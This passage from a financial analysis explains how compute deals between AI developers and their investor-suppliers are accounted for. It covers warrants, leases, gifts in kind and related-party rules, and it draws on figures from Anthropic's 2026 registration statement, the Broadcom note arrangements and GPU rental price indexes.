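The provider ends up in almost the same position as in the credits-for-shares deal. It has supplied the compute and holds shares in the developer. But the developer's cash-flow statement now shows $60 million paid for compute, whereas in the credits deal it shows none.

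The $60 million expense depends on the shares being worth what the investor paid. If they were worth only $45 million, the other $15 million would look like a payment to a customer. Under Topic 606, the US revenue standard, a supplier must deduct such payments from its revenue unless it gets a distinct good or service for them. Deloitte says the standard generally rules out "grossing up" revenue for cash that a supplier gives a customer and gets back through purchases. The supplier would report $45 million of revenue, and the developer, applying the corresponding rule for customers, would report $45 million of expense. The rule mentions goods and services but not shares, so applying it to an overpriced investment takes some judgement.

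Putting the investment and the cloud purchases in separate contracts does not settle the accounting. Deloitte advises suppliers to examine any payment they can economically link to a customer's purchases, using "reasonable judgment" about how far to look. The Federal Trade Commission found that investments and cloud contracts were linked, although its finding doesn't show that any investor overpaid. Stout's *AICPA CIMA 2025 conference day three highlights* lists circular cash flows and the difficulty of telling a sale from a financing arrangement among the recurring problems in AI infrastructure deals.

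Accountants disagree about when a supplier should deduct an up-front payment to a customer from its revenue. Suppose a supplier pays a developer $12 million to sign a one-year contract that both expect to renew twice at the same volume. Under one view, the supplier records the payment as an asset and deducts $4 million from revenue in each of the three years. Under the other, it deducts the full $12 million in the first year. According to Deloitte, FASB guidance indicates that the first approach would often be appropriate and the second sometimes would be, and that the supplier must choose based on the facts, not preference.

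### Compute with warrants attached

FASB's *ASU 2025-04* (2025) notes that customers often become entitled to a supplier's warrants (the warrants "vest") once they have bought a specified volume. In the invented example, the developer pays $60 million and receives warrants worth $12 million at the grant date, so the supplier reports $48 million of revenue.

In a worked example from Deloitte, a maker of quantum-computing chips grants a customer 300,000 warrants, each worth $15 at the grant date. A third of the warrants vest when purchases reach $10 million, another third at $12 million and the rest at $20 million. The maker expects $15 million of sales, so 200,000 warrants should vest. It deducts their $3 million value from sales and reports $12 million of revenue, a 20% discount. If it expected $20 million of sales, all the warrants would vest and the discount would be 22.5%. The recorded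 price of a chip delivered today therefore depends partly on how many more the maker expects the customer to buy.

FASB amended these rules in 2025 after hearing that companies were applying them differently. The amendment confirms that a purchase target counts as a performance condition, so the supplier must judge whether the customer will probably meet it and keep that judgement up to date. Later changes in the supplier's share price do not affect the revenue it records.

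The guidance is less explicit for the developer. The supplier's rule lists shares and warrants among the things a supplier might give a customer. The customer's rule lists cash and items the customer can apply against its bill, such as credits and vouchers, but a warrant can't be applied that way. The $48 million expense therefore relies on an analogy with the supplier's rule, which is reasonable because PwC describes the customer's rules as largely mirroring the supplier's. A developer that doubted it would reach the purchase target could record the full $60 million until reaching the target became probable.

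If the supplier's share price rises and the warrants become worth $36 million, the developer normally records the $24 million gain outside its compute expense. The developer's accounts still show $48 million for compute, even though the bundle cost it $24 million net of the gain, less than it cost the owner to supply.

Warrants can also be worth more than the purchases that earn them. A supplier that granted $70 million of warrants on $60 million of sales would have negative revenue of $10 million. The experts who advised FASB and its international counterpart on the revenue standard discussed negative revenue in 2015 without reaching a consensus. Deloitte considers it acceptable, under certain conditions, to draw on an older, withdrawn rule and report the excess as an expense.

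### Compute given to a nonprofit

A nonprofit that receives the bundle as a gift records it at fair value under Subtopic 958-605. It reports $80 million of donation income and, as it uses the machines, $80 million of expense. It pays no cash but reports a higher compute expense than a company that paid $60 million for the same hours.

The fair value may be lower than $80 million. A nonprofit valuing a gift should consider the discounts it would have received as a buyer, including quantity discounts. If any customer renting this much compute could have negotiated a price of $65 million, that is probably the better figure. List price would be appropriate only if similar buyers actually paid it.

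The accounting also depends on whether compute counts as a service or as the use of equipment, because US nonprofits can record donated services only in limited circumstances, such as when the work requires specialised skills. When FASB proposed new disclosures for gifts in kind, its examples included "the use of fixed assets or utilities", which seems the closest match for donated compute.

A discounted purchase can be partly a gift. If a provider charges a nonprofit $60 million for compute worth $80 million and intends the difference as a donation, the nonprofit records $80 million of expense and $20 million of donation income. A for-profit company with the same contract records $60 million of expense. OpenAI was a nonprofit when it named Amazon's cloud division as a donor, so Amazon's intention could have affected the compute costs OpenAI reported, even though OpenAI's bill was fixed.

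Since 2021, an amendment described in Deloitte's *FASB Issues Guidance on Not-for-Profit Entities' Presentation* has required nonprofits to report gifts in kind on a separate line from cash donations. They must also explain how they valued the gifts. If a nonprofit values a gift using prices from a market where the donor prohibits it from selling or using the gift, it must name that market, according to Journal of Accountancy's *FASB alters not-for-profit accounting rules for gifts in kind*. This would matter for cloud credits that the recipient can't resell. The amendment did not change how nonprofits measure gifts. KPMG reports that FASB decided against changing this because the fair-value rules apply to so many kinds of organisation that a change could have unintended consequences. Disputes over how to value donated goods, especially medicine, have therefore continued under the same basic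 rule.

### When a cloud contract contains a lease

A developer may be leasing machines even if its contract never uses the word "lease". Under Topic 842, which Deloitte's *3.2 Definition of a Lease* quotes, a contract contains a lease if it gives the customer "the right to control the use" of identified equipment for a period of time. Deloitte gives the example of a hospital whose cloud contract requires a dedicated server to protect patients' privacy. If the supplier is really able to swap the equipment for other machines, the contract is more likely to be for a service, according to ELFA's *Finding the hidden lease*. Ordinary cloud rentals are therefore usually services, but a contract for a supercomputer built for one developer may well be a lease.

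Deloitte's *Shooting for the cloud* explains that a customer with a lease must show an asset for its right to use the machines and a liability for the payments it owes. The lease can also change where the cost appears in the accounts. Suppose the developer pays the $60 million in three year-end instalments of $20 million, and its borrowing rate is 8%. Under a US operating lease, it reports $20 million a year as lease cost. Under IFRS 16, which treats nearly all leases as a form of borrowing, it reports about $51.5 million of depreciation over the three years and $8.5 million of interest. If it leaves the interest out of its research costs, it reports 14% less for the same machines than it would under the US lease.

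US rules use a similar split for finance leases, which include leases that last for most of the equipment's useful life. A three-year rental covers the whole life of a chip that lasts three years, but only half the life of one that lasts six. The assumed life of a chip can therefore affect how a renter reports its compute, as well as an owner's depreciation.

Deloitte points out that the amendments on share incentives for customers do not directly address shares that a lessor gives a lessee. A developer that leases a dedicated cluster and receives warrants from the supplier would therefore have to determine the accounting treatment by analogy to other rules.

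### What the supplier reports

A supplier paid in its customer's shares records their fair value as revenue. Shares are the most common form of non-cash payment for goods and services, according to RevenueHub's *Noncash Consideration* (2021). Companies have differed over which accounting rules apply while the supplier is still earning the shares. FASB's *ASU 2025-07* (2025) is meant to reduce these differences and becomes mandatory for financial years beginning after 15 December 2026.

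Deloitte's *FASB Amends Guidance on Derivatives Scope Refinements* (2025) illustrates the amended rule with a company that sells 100 widgets for 100 of its customer's shares. The shares are worth $10 each when the parties sign and $15 when the last widget arrives. The company records $1,000 of revenue and a $500 investment gain. Likewise, the provider of the compute bundle would report $70 million of revenue even if the developer's shares doubled before the provider delivered the last hour. If the shares fell, revenue would stay the same and the provider would have to consider a separate loss. Deloitte notes that companies will need judgement to choose how to measure that loss.

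US rules presume that a provider with 20% or more of a developer's voting shares has significant influence over it. Such a provider normally uses the equity method, which means it also reports its share of the developer's profit or loss. Part of any discount then comes back to the provider through that share, as with Microsoft's 27% of OpenAI. If the provider owns 25% of the developer, selling the bundle for $20 million less than the market price reduces its reported pre-tax profit by only $15 million. The equity method doesn't reduce the provider's revenue, which is the full amount of the sale.

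If the provider controlled the developer, it would combine the two companies' accounts and cancel the sale between them, leaving only the $30 million it cost to supply the compute. An AI lab inside a cloud company can therefore have much lower compute costs in its parent's accounts than an independent developer using the same machines.

### The evidence behind a fair value

Several of these entries depend on an estimate of fair value. Deloitte's *Appendix C — Glossary of Selected Terms* defines fair value under Topic 820 as the price a seller would receive. Topic 820 sorts the evidence for that value into three levels and gives priority to market prices. Topic 718 measures share payments in its own, closely related way.

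| Level | Evidence | Example from a compute deal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Quoted prices for the identical item in an active market | Ordinary shares in a listed chip supplier |
| 2 | Other observable evidence, such as prices for similar items | A short rental of common chips, valued from similar rentals |
| 3 | Evidence that outsiders can't observe, including the company's own assumptions | A three-year rental of a custom-built cluster |

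Accountants assign a valuation the level of the weakest evidence that significantly affects the result. The bundle's $80 million market price might be Level 2 if many customers rent the same chips for similar periods. If the company has to adjust those rental prices heavily for the size of the cluster, its network or the length of the contract, the valuation is Level 3, and another competent accountant might arrive at $65 million or $95 million.

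In *Topic 5*, SEC staff set out a similar order of preference for valuing a bank's bad loans. They start with the asset's price in an active market, then look to sales of similar assets, and use a cash-flow forecast only when neither is available. For compute, that forecast would be especially uncertain because it would depend on future demand for the chips.

A restriction on a credit, such as an expiry date, lowers its fair value only if it would also bind a buyer.

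### Whether a company must restate a low price

A developer does not have to replace a $60 million contract price with the $80 million market price merely because an investor is involved. Topic 850 requires a company to disclose material transactions with related parties but, as the SEC staff note, does not address how to measure them. Companies therefore generally record such transactions "at the amounts indicated by their terms". The staff explain that disclosure compensates for a price that may not be an arm's-length one, since a more faithful figure may be impossible to determine.

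The international standard, IAS 24, is also a disclosure rule. Under both standards, a company may claim that a related-party deal was on arm's-length terms only if it can substantiate the claim. Neither requires the company to state what an unrelated customer would have paid.

Some cloud investors may not count as related parties. US rules treat a company's principal owners, defined as those with more than 10% of the votes, as related parties. Anthropic's strategic partners hold non-voting shares, which would not count towards that threshold, but an investor can also be a related party because of its influence over the company.

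Under Topic 5.T, SEC staff require a company to record an expense when a principal stockholder pays it to someone else on the company's behalf. In their example, a stockholder settles a lawsuit against the company by giving the plaintiff some of its own shares. The company must record the value of those shares as an expense and as a capital contribution from the stockholder. Likewise, if a major investor paid the developer's $60 million bill at another company's cloud, the developer would have to record a $60 million expense. But if the investor supplied the compute from its own data centres and charged $20 million, the developer would generally record $20 million. SEC staff distinguish the two because a payment to an outsider provides a reliable amount to record.

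Free compute from an investor is harder to account for. According to the *Financial Reporting Manual*, a company's accounts should reflect all its costs of doing business, including those borne by "parent and others", but the company need not impute costs that nobody incurred. This could support recording an expense of $30 million for the bundle, the amount the investor spent to provide it, but not adding the $50 million of profit the investor gave up by not renting the machines to someone else.

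The rules are firmer for subsidiaries. In the SEC's *Codification of Staff Accounting Bulletins*, staff expect a subsidiary that is going public to include the expenses its parent incurred on its behalf. If the difference is material, the subsidiary must also estimate, where practicable, what those expenses would have been had it been unaffiliated. An AI lab separating from a cloud company could thus report $30 million for the bundle in its income statement and estimate in a footnote that it would have spent $80 million as an unaffiliated company. An independent developer with a 25% cloud investor has no such duty, although readers of its accounts would find the same comparison useful.

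A public offering can also reveal how a special price affected a company's results. If a principal shareholder plans to start charging for services it used to provide free, SEC staff may require pro forma figures showing what those results would have been under the new terms.

Regulators can require more than this. In 2003 the SEC told broker-dealers to record the value of goods and services that other companies provided for their business, according to FindLaw's *SEC Issues New Interpretation on Expense Sharing*. For AI data centres, the SEC has emphasised clear disclosure. Sheri York, a deputy chief accountant at the SEC, told a conference in May 2026 that investors benefit when they can see how the parts of a deal fit together, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Calls for Clear Disclosure About AI Data Center Financing* (2026).

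Tax authorities may be more willing to replace the contract price. They can generally adjust prices between related companies to what unrelated companies would have agreed. Bloomberg Government's *Circular AI Deals Threaten to Trip Transfer Pricing Rules* (2026) quotes tax specialists who think the growing ties between AI developers and their investors could lead authorities to ask whether the companies are related for tax purposes. If the authorities decided they were, a developer could report a compute expense of $60 million in its accounts and $80 million in its tax return.

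## What the filed accounts of developers and their suppliers show

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic has published its own figures, because it applied to sell shares. Several of its suppliers also file accounts, so readers can compare how each side reports the same deal.

The first version of Anthropic's registration statement, dated 26 October 2026, contains accounts up to 30 June. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 2 November, extends them to 30 September, and its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, gives an expected price of $70 to $78 a share. Unless the text names another version, the costs and commitments below come from Amendment No. 1. Its quarterly accounts are unaudited, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

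### Compute costs against revenue

Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and spent $9.86 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). That is 58 cents per dollar of revenue. Compute costs rose about 77% from the second quarter, while revenue rose 47%. These growth rates imply that compute cost about $5.6 billion in the second quarter, or 48 cents per dollar of revenue.

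Some of that increase came from higher prices. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. It attributes the change mainly to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations and $5.0 billion spent on compute rented at short notice. It says this compute cost "significantly more" than similar compute under its multi-year contracts.

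If the whole $5.0 billion is part of the $9.86 billion, about half of the quarter's compute bill was charged at the higher rate. "Significantly more" doesn't specify the premium, but if it was 50%, the same machines would have cost $3.3 billion under multi-year contracts, and the quarter's bill would have been 17% lower. If it was 100%, the bill would have been 25% lower. Even a 13% premium would have cost Anthropic slightly more than its operating loss.

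So Anthropic paid at least two contract prices for comparable machines in the same months. If it charges its safety team the average rate, the company's need for extra capacity at short notice made the team's experiments more expensive that quarter, even if the experiments hadn't changed.

These totals also cast doubt on the $9.7 billion that Kahn reports for research compute in the first half of the year. Adding the $2.4 billion cost of serving customers gives $12.1 billion. If $5.6 billion of that fell in the second quarter, compute cost $6.5 billion in the first quarter, when revenue was less than half the second quarter's, which seems very unlikely for a company growing so fast.

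Kahn also reports that Anthropic says it makes more than two dollars of revenue for every dollar it spends on computing infrastructure. If that held for the whole half-year, compute cost at most $8.1 billion, of which research could account for about $5.7 billion. The $9.7 billion probably includes salaries and other research costs. Multiplying that figure by a safety percentage would then overstate the cost of safety compute by 70% or more.

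### The minimum commitments

Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases total about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects to incur nearly half of the total before the end of 2030 and to pay $69.8 billion in the 12 months after 30 September 2026. About $213.8 billion is under arrangements that include a right to terminate or that depend on conditions not yet met.

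The firmest part is what Anthropic owes the three large clouds.

| Supplier | Minimum | Period | Average per year | Anthropic's way out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion | Pays any shortfall |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion | Pays any shortfall; can cancel if Amazon commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it |
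| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion | Can cancel after a breach, or cancel capacity Microsoft hasn't delivered |

These minimums add up to $276.2 billion, about 31% of all the commitments. The version filed a week earlier put Google's minimum at $114.5 billion. According to Sean, Google may supply a further $125–150 billion of compute between 2028 and 2031, which Anthropic leaves out of its table of obligations. *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) lists two other large items from the October version, $161.2 billion of equipment leases with the chip designer Broadcom and up to $120.5 billion of capacity from SpaceX's AI subsidiary.

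A minimum in dollars doesn't fix an hourly price, because it doesn't specify how many hours the money buys. The effective price also depends on how much Anthropic uses. If it used only $90 billion of Google's services over the life of the contract, it would still owe $121.3 billion, so each hour it used would cost 35% more than the contract rate.

The payment schedule is also a poor guide to annual compute costs. At the third-quarter rate, costs would come to about $39 billion a year, whereas $69.8 billion falls due in the next 12 months. Growth presumably explains much of the difference. But some payments may be for equipment or capacity that isn't yet running, in which case the cash would be paid before the expense is recorded.

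Anthropic also pays Amazon, Google and Microsoft a fee when customers buy its models through their cloud marketplaces. These sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). A cloud provider could therefore discount its compute and recover the difference through a higher sales fee, much as Microsoft takes a share of OpenAI's revenue on top of its hourly rate.

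### The prices Anthropic and its suppliers withhold

Anthropic attached 33 exhibits to its October filing, including financing agreements with Amazon, Google and Broadcom and a chip lease. US rules let a company black out information that it treats as confidential and that isn't material to investors. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Anthropic withheld several terms under these rules, including the price of each pod of chips, the revenue targets attached to Google's funding, the units of capacity attached to Amazon's funding, and several prices at which debt converts into shares.

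The missing terms link funding to compute. Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic's revenue. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by Cape Fear Advisors, Amazon's filings describe a credit facility that becomes available to Anthropic as Amazon meets milestones for delivering compute. Anthropic can draw on it by issuing convertible notes or, after a listing, ordinary shares.

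The figures that Rijo, Sean and Kahn take from the registration statement include no hourly rate, no list price, and no total for discounts, credits or prepayments. An outsider can't tell from them whether Anthropic pays 20% or 80% of the list price. The compute cost is useful as a total, but it is based on contract prices that outsiders can't check against the market.

The suppliers' filings fill few of these gaps. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's amended prospectus of 10 November with everything its partners had filed that year. It counted 18 relationships, treating an investment and a supply contract with the same company as two. Only four are named in both Anthropic's prospectus and the partner's filings: those with Amazon, Broadcom, SpaceX and the data-centre company Nscale.

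Whether a supplier names Anthropic depends largely on how much the contract matters to that supplier. Akamai, a much smaller cloud company than Alphabet or Microsoft, disclosed a commitment from Anthropic of about $11.6 billion over seven years, or 39% of Akamai's revenue each year. Anthropic's prospectus doesn't mention Akamai. Anthropic's contract with Google is worth about 4% of Alphabet's annual revenue, and Alphabet refers only to "a private company". Microsoft doesn't name Anthropic in its 2026 filings either.

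Amazon is the exception, since it names Anthropic even though the contract is worth only 1.5% of its revenue. Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026) quotes a passage from Amazon's quarterly report that values the investment to the nearest $100 million but describes the supply deal only as a commercial arrangement, mainly for cloud services and including the use of Amazon's chips.

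### Paying chip rent with Broadcom's notes

The Broadcom agreement is the best-documented case of a supplier accepting something other than cash. An Anthropic subsidiary leases equipment from Broadcom and owes it quarterly fees. Under a separate agreement, effective 31 March 2026, Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion in notes from Anthropic instead of cash for those fees. Anthropic can't use the notes to raise money for anything else. According to Rijo, the agreement rules out paying any of the money to Anthropic in cash.

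The notes normally carry interest of 9% a year, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". Each quarter, Broadcom adds the interest to the amount owed instead of collecting it, so the next quarter's interest is higher.

The table follows a single $1 billion rent payment. Its two illustrative assumptions are that the machines are on an operating lease, so the rent counts as compute expense in the quarter they run, and that Anthropic repays the note in cash after five years.

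| Stage | Compute expense | Interest expense | Cash paid | Owed to Broadcom at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rent falls due and Anthropic issues a note | $1.00 billion | – | – | $1.00 billion |
| First year | – | $0.09 billion | – | $1.09 billion |
| Second to fifth years | – | $0.47 billion | – | $1.56 billion |
| Repayment | – | – | $1.56 billion | – |

The accounts show $1 billion of compute expense but no cash paid in the quarter when researchers use the machines, so valuing that quarter's research by the cash it used would put the cost of the machines at zero. The $1.56 billion cash payment appears five years later, when the accounts show no compute expense.

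Whether the extra $0.56 billion belongs in the price of compute depends on the interest rate Anthropic would have paid elsewhere. If other lenders would also have charged 9%, the interest is the cost of paying later, and the compute cost $1 billion. If Anthropic could have borrowed at 6%, the promise to pay $1.56 billion in five years was worth $1.16 billion on the day it issued the note, so Broadcom charged 16% more than the stated rent. If other lenders would have charged 13%, the promise was worth only $0.82 billion, and the rent included an 18% discount. The stated rent alone therefore doesn't show whether the contract contains a premium or a subsidy.

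The $42 billion of notes could cover about a quarter of the $161.2 billion of Broadcom leases. If Anthropic had issued them all at once, the first year's interest would be about $3.9 billion. But Anthropic doesn't seem to have issued any of them yet. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Amazon holds every outstanding Anthropic note, so the Broadcom notes can't yet explain any gap between expense and cash in the third quarter.

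Broadcom also supports Anthropic with a guarantee. According to Cape Fear Advisors, a company set up for the purpose borrowed about $35 billion to buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic, and Broadcom guaranteed $29 billion of that debt. Lenders accept a lower interest rate when a large company guarantees the debt. If the guarantee cut the rate on that $29 billion by two percentage points, it would save $580 million a year, and some of that saving could reach Anthropic as lower rent. Anthropic would then record a smaller compute expense that didn't show Broadcom's contribution.

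Broadcom's claim on Anthropic grows as Anthropic uses its machines, but under an older arrangement, Google's claim on Tempus AI, a US health-data company, shrinks with use. In June 2020 Tempus issued Google a $330 million convertible note in connection with a contract for Google's cloud. The two companies later converted $80 million of it into shares, leaving $250 million. According to Tempus's 2024 registration statement, which includes audited accounts, the amount owed falls each year under a formula based on how much Tempus has used Google's cloud.

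The reduction works like a volume rebate. If Tempus paid $50 million for cloud services in a year and the formula canceled $10 million of its debt, the services would have cost it $40 million. The accounting rule for rebates seems to lead to the same expense. But the cloud invoices would show $50 million, and someone who read the cloud contract without the note would overstate the price by a quarter.

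### Why the investor-suppliers are not "related parties"

A US prospectus has a section on the company's main shareholders. Another section gives the approximate dollar value of each of the company's transactions with "related persons", who are mostly directors, executives, their families and anyone who holds more than 5% of a class of voting shares. That section would be an obvious place to look for what a developer pays investors that sell it compute.

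Amazon and Google, Anthropic's largest investor-suppliers, don't appear there because their shares carry no votes. They hold Class N shares, which Anthropic describes as identical to its ordinary Class A shares except for voting and conversion. The contracts cap Amazon's ownership at 12% and Google's at 14.99%, according to Cape Fear Advisors. If their shares had votes, either company would count as a related person with a stake close to its cap, because both caps are far above the 5% threshold.

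The rule is meant to catch people who can use their votes to obtain favourable deals from the company. The concern with Amazon is somewhat different. Whether or not it has votes, Amazon has influence over Anthropic because it supplies machines and money, and its economic stake gives it a reason to care about Anthropic's profits as well as its own cloud revenue.

Anthropic describes these suppliers elsewhere in the prospectus, including their minimum commitments, but readers lose a routine statement of how much it paid each of them in a given year. OpenAI's leaked accounts show how useful such a statement can be, since they identify Microsoft's share of research costs and of cost of revenue separately. The Class N shares generally become voting shares once they pass to an unaffiliated buyer, but the holder is then no longer the supplier.

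### One set of notes, two values

Amazon and Anthropic both have to state the fair value of the notes Amazon holds. On 30 September 2026, Amazon valued them at $146.2 billion and Anthropic at $130.5 billion. The $15.7 billion gap is larger than Anthropic's compute bill for the quarter. Neither figure comes from audited year-end accounts, but both companies have auditors and apply the same US definition of fair value.

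Amazon and Anthropic disagree about the price of an Anthropic share. Cape Fear Advisors converts Amazon's valuation of the notes to about $79.44 per ordinary share and Anthropic's to about $70.91. Dividing either valuation by its share price gives about 1.84 billion shares, so the companies agree on how many shares the notes convert into. Anthropic later set a range of $70 to $78 for its share sale, almost entirely between the two prices.

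Cape Fear Advisors gives two reasons why Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations might differ somewhat. Amazon is valuing an asset and Anthropic a liability, so they start from different positions. The fair value of a debt also has to reflect the creditworthiness of the company that owes it. These reasons don't explain why the gap should be as large as 12%, and the companies haven't explained it either.

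Amazon's own books contain a wider gap. Amazon values its preferred shares in Anthropic at $92.5 billion, or about $56.40 per ordinary share, roughly 30% less than the value it gives the notes. The values differ because Amazon revalues the notes every quarter, taking expected share sales into account, but adjusts the preferred shares only when it can observe a new price. The last such price was $58.90, from Anthropic's funding round in May and June.

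Amazon's valuation of the notes more than tripled in six months, from $42.2 billion on 31 March 2026, according to Calcbench's extract. Of that $42.2 billion, $36.3 billion was unrealised gain, which suggests that Amazon had paid about $6 billion for the notes. Amazon records the gain outside its ordinary profit, but Anthropic has to include its side of the revaluation in its net loss. Anthropic's charge was $94.3 billion for the first nine months of 2026 and, like the first-half loss, did not pay for any compute.

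The uncertainty would also affect the recorded expense of any compute that a developer bought with shares. If Anthropic had given a supplier 10 million shares for compute on 30 September, its expense under US rules for the same number of GPU-hours would have been $709 million at its own valuation and $794 million at Amazon's.

Amazon valued its Anthropic notes and preferred shares at $238.7 billion, and its filings listed about $18 billion invested, according to EconoTimes. That paper gain is twice the $110 billion that Anthropic has promised to spend on Amazon's cloud through 2036, so Amazon could give away all of that compute and still be well ahead on paper. There is no evidence that it has given any away, but it has less reason than most suppliers to insist on the market rate.

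### Microsoft's stake and AMD's warrants

Microsoft's accounts separate its stake in OpenAI, which it records using the equity method, from its sales to OpenAI. Microsoft reported that by the end of September 2025 it had provided $11.6 billion of the $13 billion it had committed, and that its share of OpenAI's losses had reduced its net income for the quarter by $3.1 billion. In the following quarter, OpenAI's reorganisation gave Microsoft a net gain of $7.6 billion.

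Microsoft combines OpenAI's cloud payments with those of other customers in its revenue. In January 2026 it told investors that about 45% of its $625 billion backlog of commercial contracts came from OpenAI. That is about $281 billion of future sales, but the figure doesn't show how many hours of computing they cover.

OpenAI's leaked accounts are more informative about past sales. Cape Fear Advisors notes that OpenAI's $17.2 billion of costs from Microsoft in 2025 included about 81% of its cost of revenue. Microsoft was also a $303 million customer of OpenAI. Subtracting Microsoft's share of OpenAI's losses from Microsoft's sales to OpenAI would not give a "true" price of compute, because the losses also reflect salaries, other suppliers and changes in the value of OpenAI's financing. Microsoft could make a healthy profit on every GPU-hour while its stake lost money.

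In October 2025, AMD, a chip maker that competes with Nvidia, granted OpenAI a warrant to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. OpenAI earns the shares in stages as its purchases of AMD's chips grow from one gigawatt to six. AMD's share price must also reach a series of targets, the last of which is $600.

AMD's shares traded at about $165 just before the announcement, which made 160 million of them worth about $26 billion. Under the revenue rules, AMD deducts the warrant's grant-date value from its sales as OpenAI buys the chips. That value should be below $26 billion, since OpenAI might miss some of the targets. If OpenAI met all of them, the shares would be worth at least $96 billion, but AMD's deduction wouldn't rise. Over the whole deal, AMD could therefore report $70 billion more in revenue from the chips than OpenAI had in effect paid.

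The benefit is even harder to allocate to an hour of compute if OpenAI rents the AMD chips from a cloud company. The cloud company would charge its normal rent and AMD would provide the shares, so a record of hourly rents would not include the rebate.

Anthropic has received a similar benefit on a smaller scale. In Anthropic's prospectus, Cape Fear Advisors found a warrant from one of the developer's lessors, valued at $1,128 million. Anthropic doesn't name the lessor, so a reader can't match the warrant to a lease or tell which machines it made cheaper.

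### What an outsider can infer about one hour

Anthropic's accounts give its total spending on compute, but not the price per chip-hour or the number of hours. At an average of $2 per chip-hour, the $9.86 billion it spent in the third quarter would pay for about 4.9 billion hours, or 2.2 million chips running around the clock. At $4, it would pay for half as many. Someone with an independent estimate of the number of chips, perhaps based on the power its data centres use, could work out the average price. The result would be rough, because the total includes some infrastructure and covers chips from at least four designers.

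The debt behind the leased Google chips allows a different estimate. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* puts it at roughly $35 billion for more than one gigawatt of systems. If the capacity is exactly one gigawatt and runs continuously for five years, the debt comes to $0.80 per hour for each kilowatt, or $0.97 with interest at an assumed 7%. A chip that needs one kilowatt, including its share of cooling and networking, would therefore have to earn its owner about $1 an hour just to repay the loan with interest.

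That is a hardware cost, not Anthropic's rent. Power, the building and the lessor's profit would add to it, as would idle time or any part of the purchase price that the debt didn't cover. A longer life for the chips or any capacity above one gigawatt would reduce it. The estimate still helps rule out some prices. For example, a long-term rent of $0.30 an hour for such a chip would imply that someone was taking a large loss.

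The form of payment can change the measured cost of a single hour of compute. Suppose the rent on one of these chips was $1.50 an hour and Anthropic paid it with a Broadcom note that it repaid after five years. Its accounts would show a compute expense of $1.50, but it would pay no cash in the year of the experiment and $2.34 in the year of repayment.

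## Market rents, owners' costs and training-cost studies

An outsider can estimate the value of a developer's compute without seeing its contract, either from what other customers pay to rent the same chips or from what the chips cost to own. In late 2026 the two methods give very different results. Nvidia's B200, a recent AI chip, rents for about $8 an hour without a commitment, while owning one probably costs a large buyer less than $2 an hour.

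### Rental prices in late 2026

The H100, which Nvidia released in 2022, has the best price data. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks the prices that 75 providers post. In November 2026 the median H100 price was $3.92 an hour on demand (without a commitment) and $3.26 for customers who reserved machines in advance.

Customers seem to pay less than advertised prices. According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), an index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour on 16 October, when the median advertised price was $3.53. The index covers neoclouds, smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI chips, and gives more weight to large rentals. EconoTimes warns that the two measures use different data, so the 29% gap is only a rough guide to the discount.

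The largest clouds charge more. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, sells reservations lasting from a day to several weeks. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* listed a US price of $5.19 per H100-hour before an October 2026 update, and IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, since updated) lists the new price as $5.97. Google's on-demand price was about $11.06 in July, when the cheapest marketplaces charged $1.38, according to IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026). The table also includes Nebius, a neocloud that raised its prices in October, according to TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*.

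| Price per chip-hour | H100 | B200 | B300 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completed neocloud rentals, mid-October (EconoTimes) | $2.74 | – | – |
| Median reserved price, November (Sarı) | $3.26 | – | $5.02 |
| Median on-demand price, November (Sarı) | $3.92 | $7.99 | $9.32 |
| Nebius on demand, from October (TMTPost) | $4.50 | $8.50 | $9.50 |
| AWS short reservation, before the October update (AWS) | $5.19 | $12.36 | $14.04 |

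Some of the spread reflects differences in what the customer gets, since two listings for the same chip can differ in memory, networking, region and terms of service. Availability also matters, because only 30% of the H100 listings and 15% of the B200 listings that Sarı examined showed confirmed stock.

The discount for a longer commitment is easiest to measure within one company's price list. Holori's *AWS p6-b200.48xlarge Price* lists an AWS machine with eight B200s at $89.72 an hour on a one-year plan and $49.22 on the cheapest three-year plan, or $11.22 and $6.15 per chip. The three-year price is 57% below the on-demand price of roughly $14 per chip, close to the 56% discount that the Federal Trade Commission found Google offering to any customer. Sarı's medians suggest a discount of only 17% for reserving an H100, but they come from different sets of providers and combine commitments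 of different lengths.

### Two years of price changes

H100 rents fell until late 2025 and then rose sharply. The research firm SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers of compute each month and also arranges some rentals. The ranges below, from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, cover the middle half of the prices it found.

| Period | H100 on demand | H100 on a one-year contract |
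| --- | --- | --- |
| Third quarter of 2024 | $3.45 | $2.15–2.45 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $2.85–3.15 | $1.90–2.10 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $2.50–3.00 | $1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.45–1.95 |
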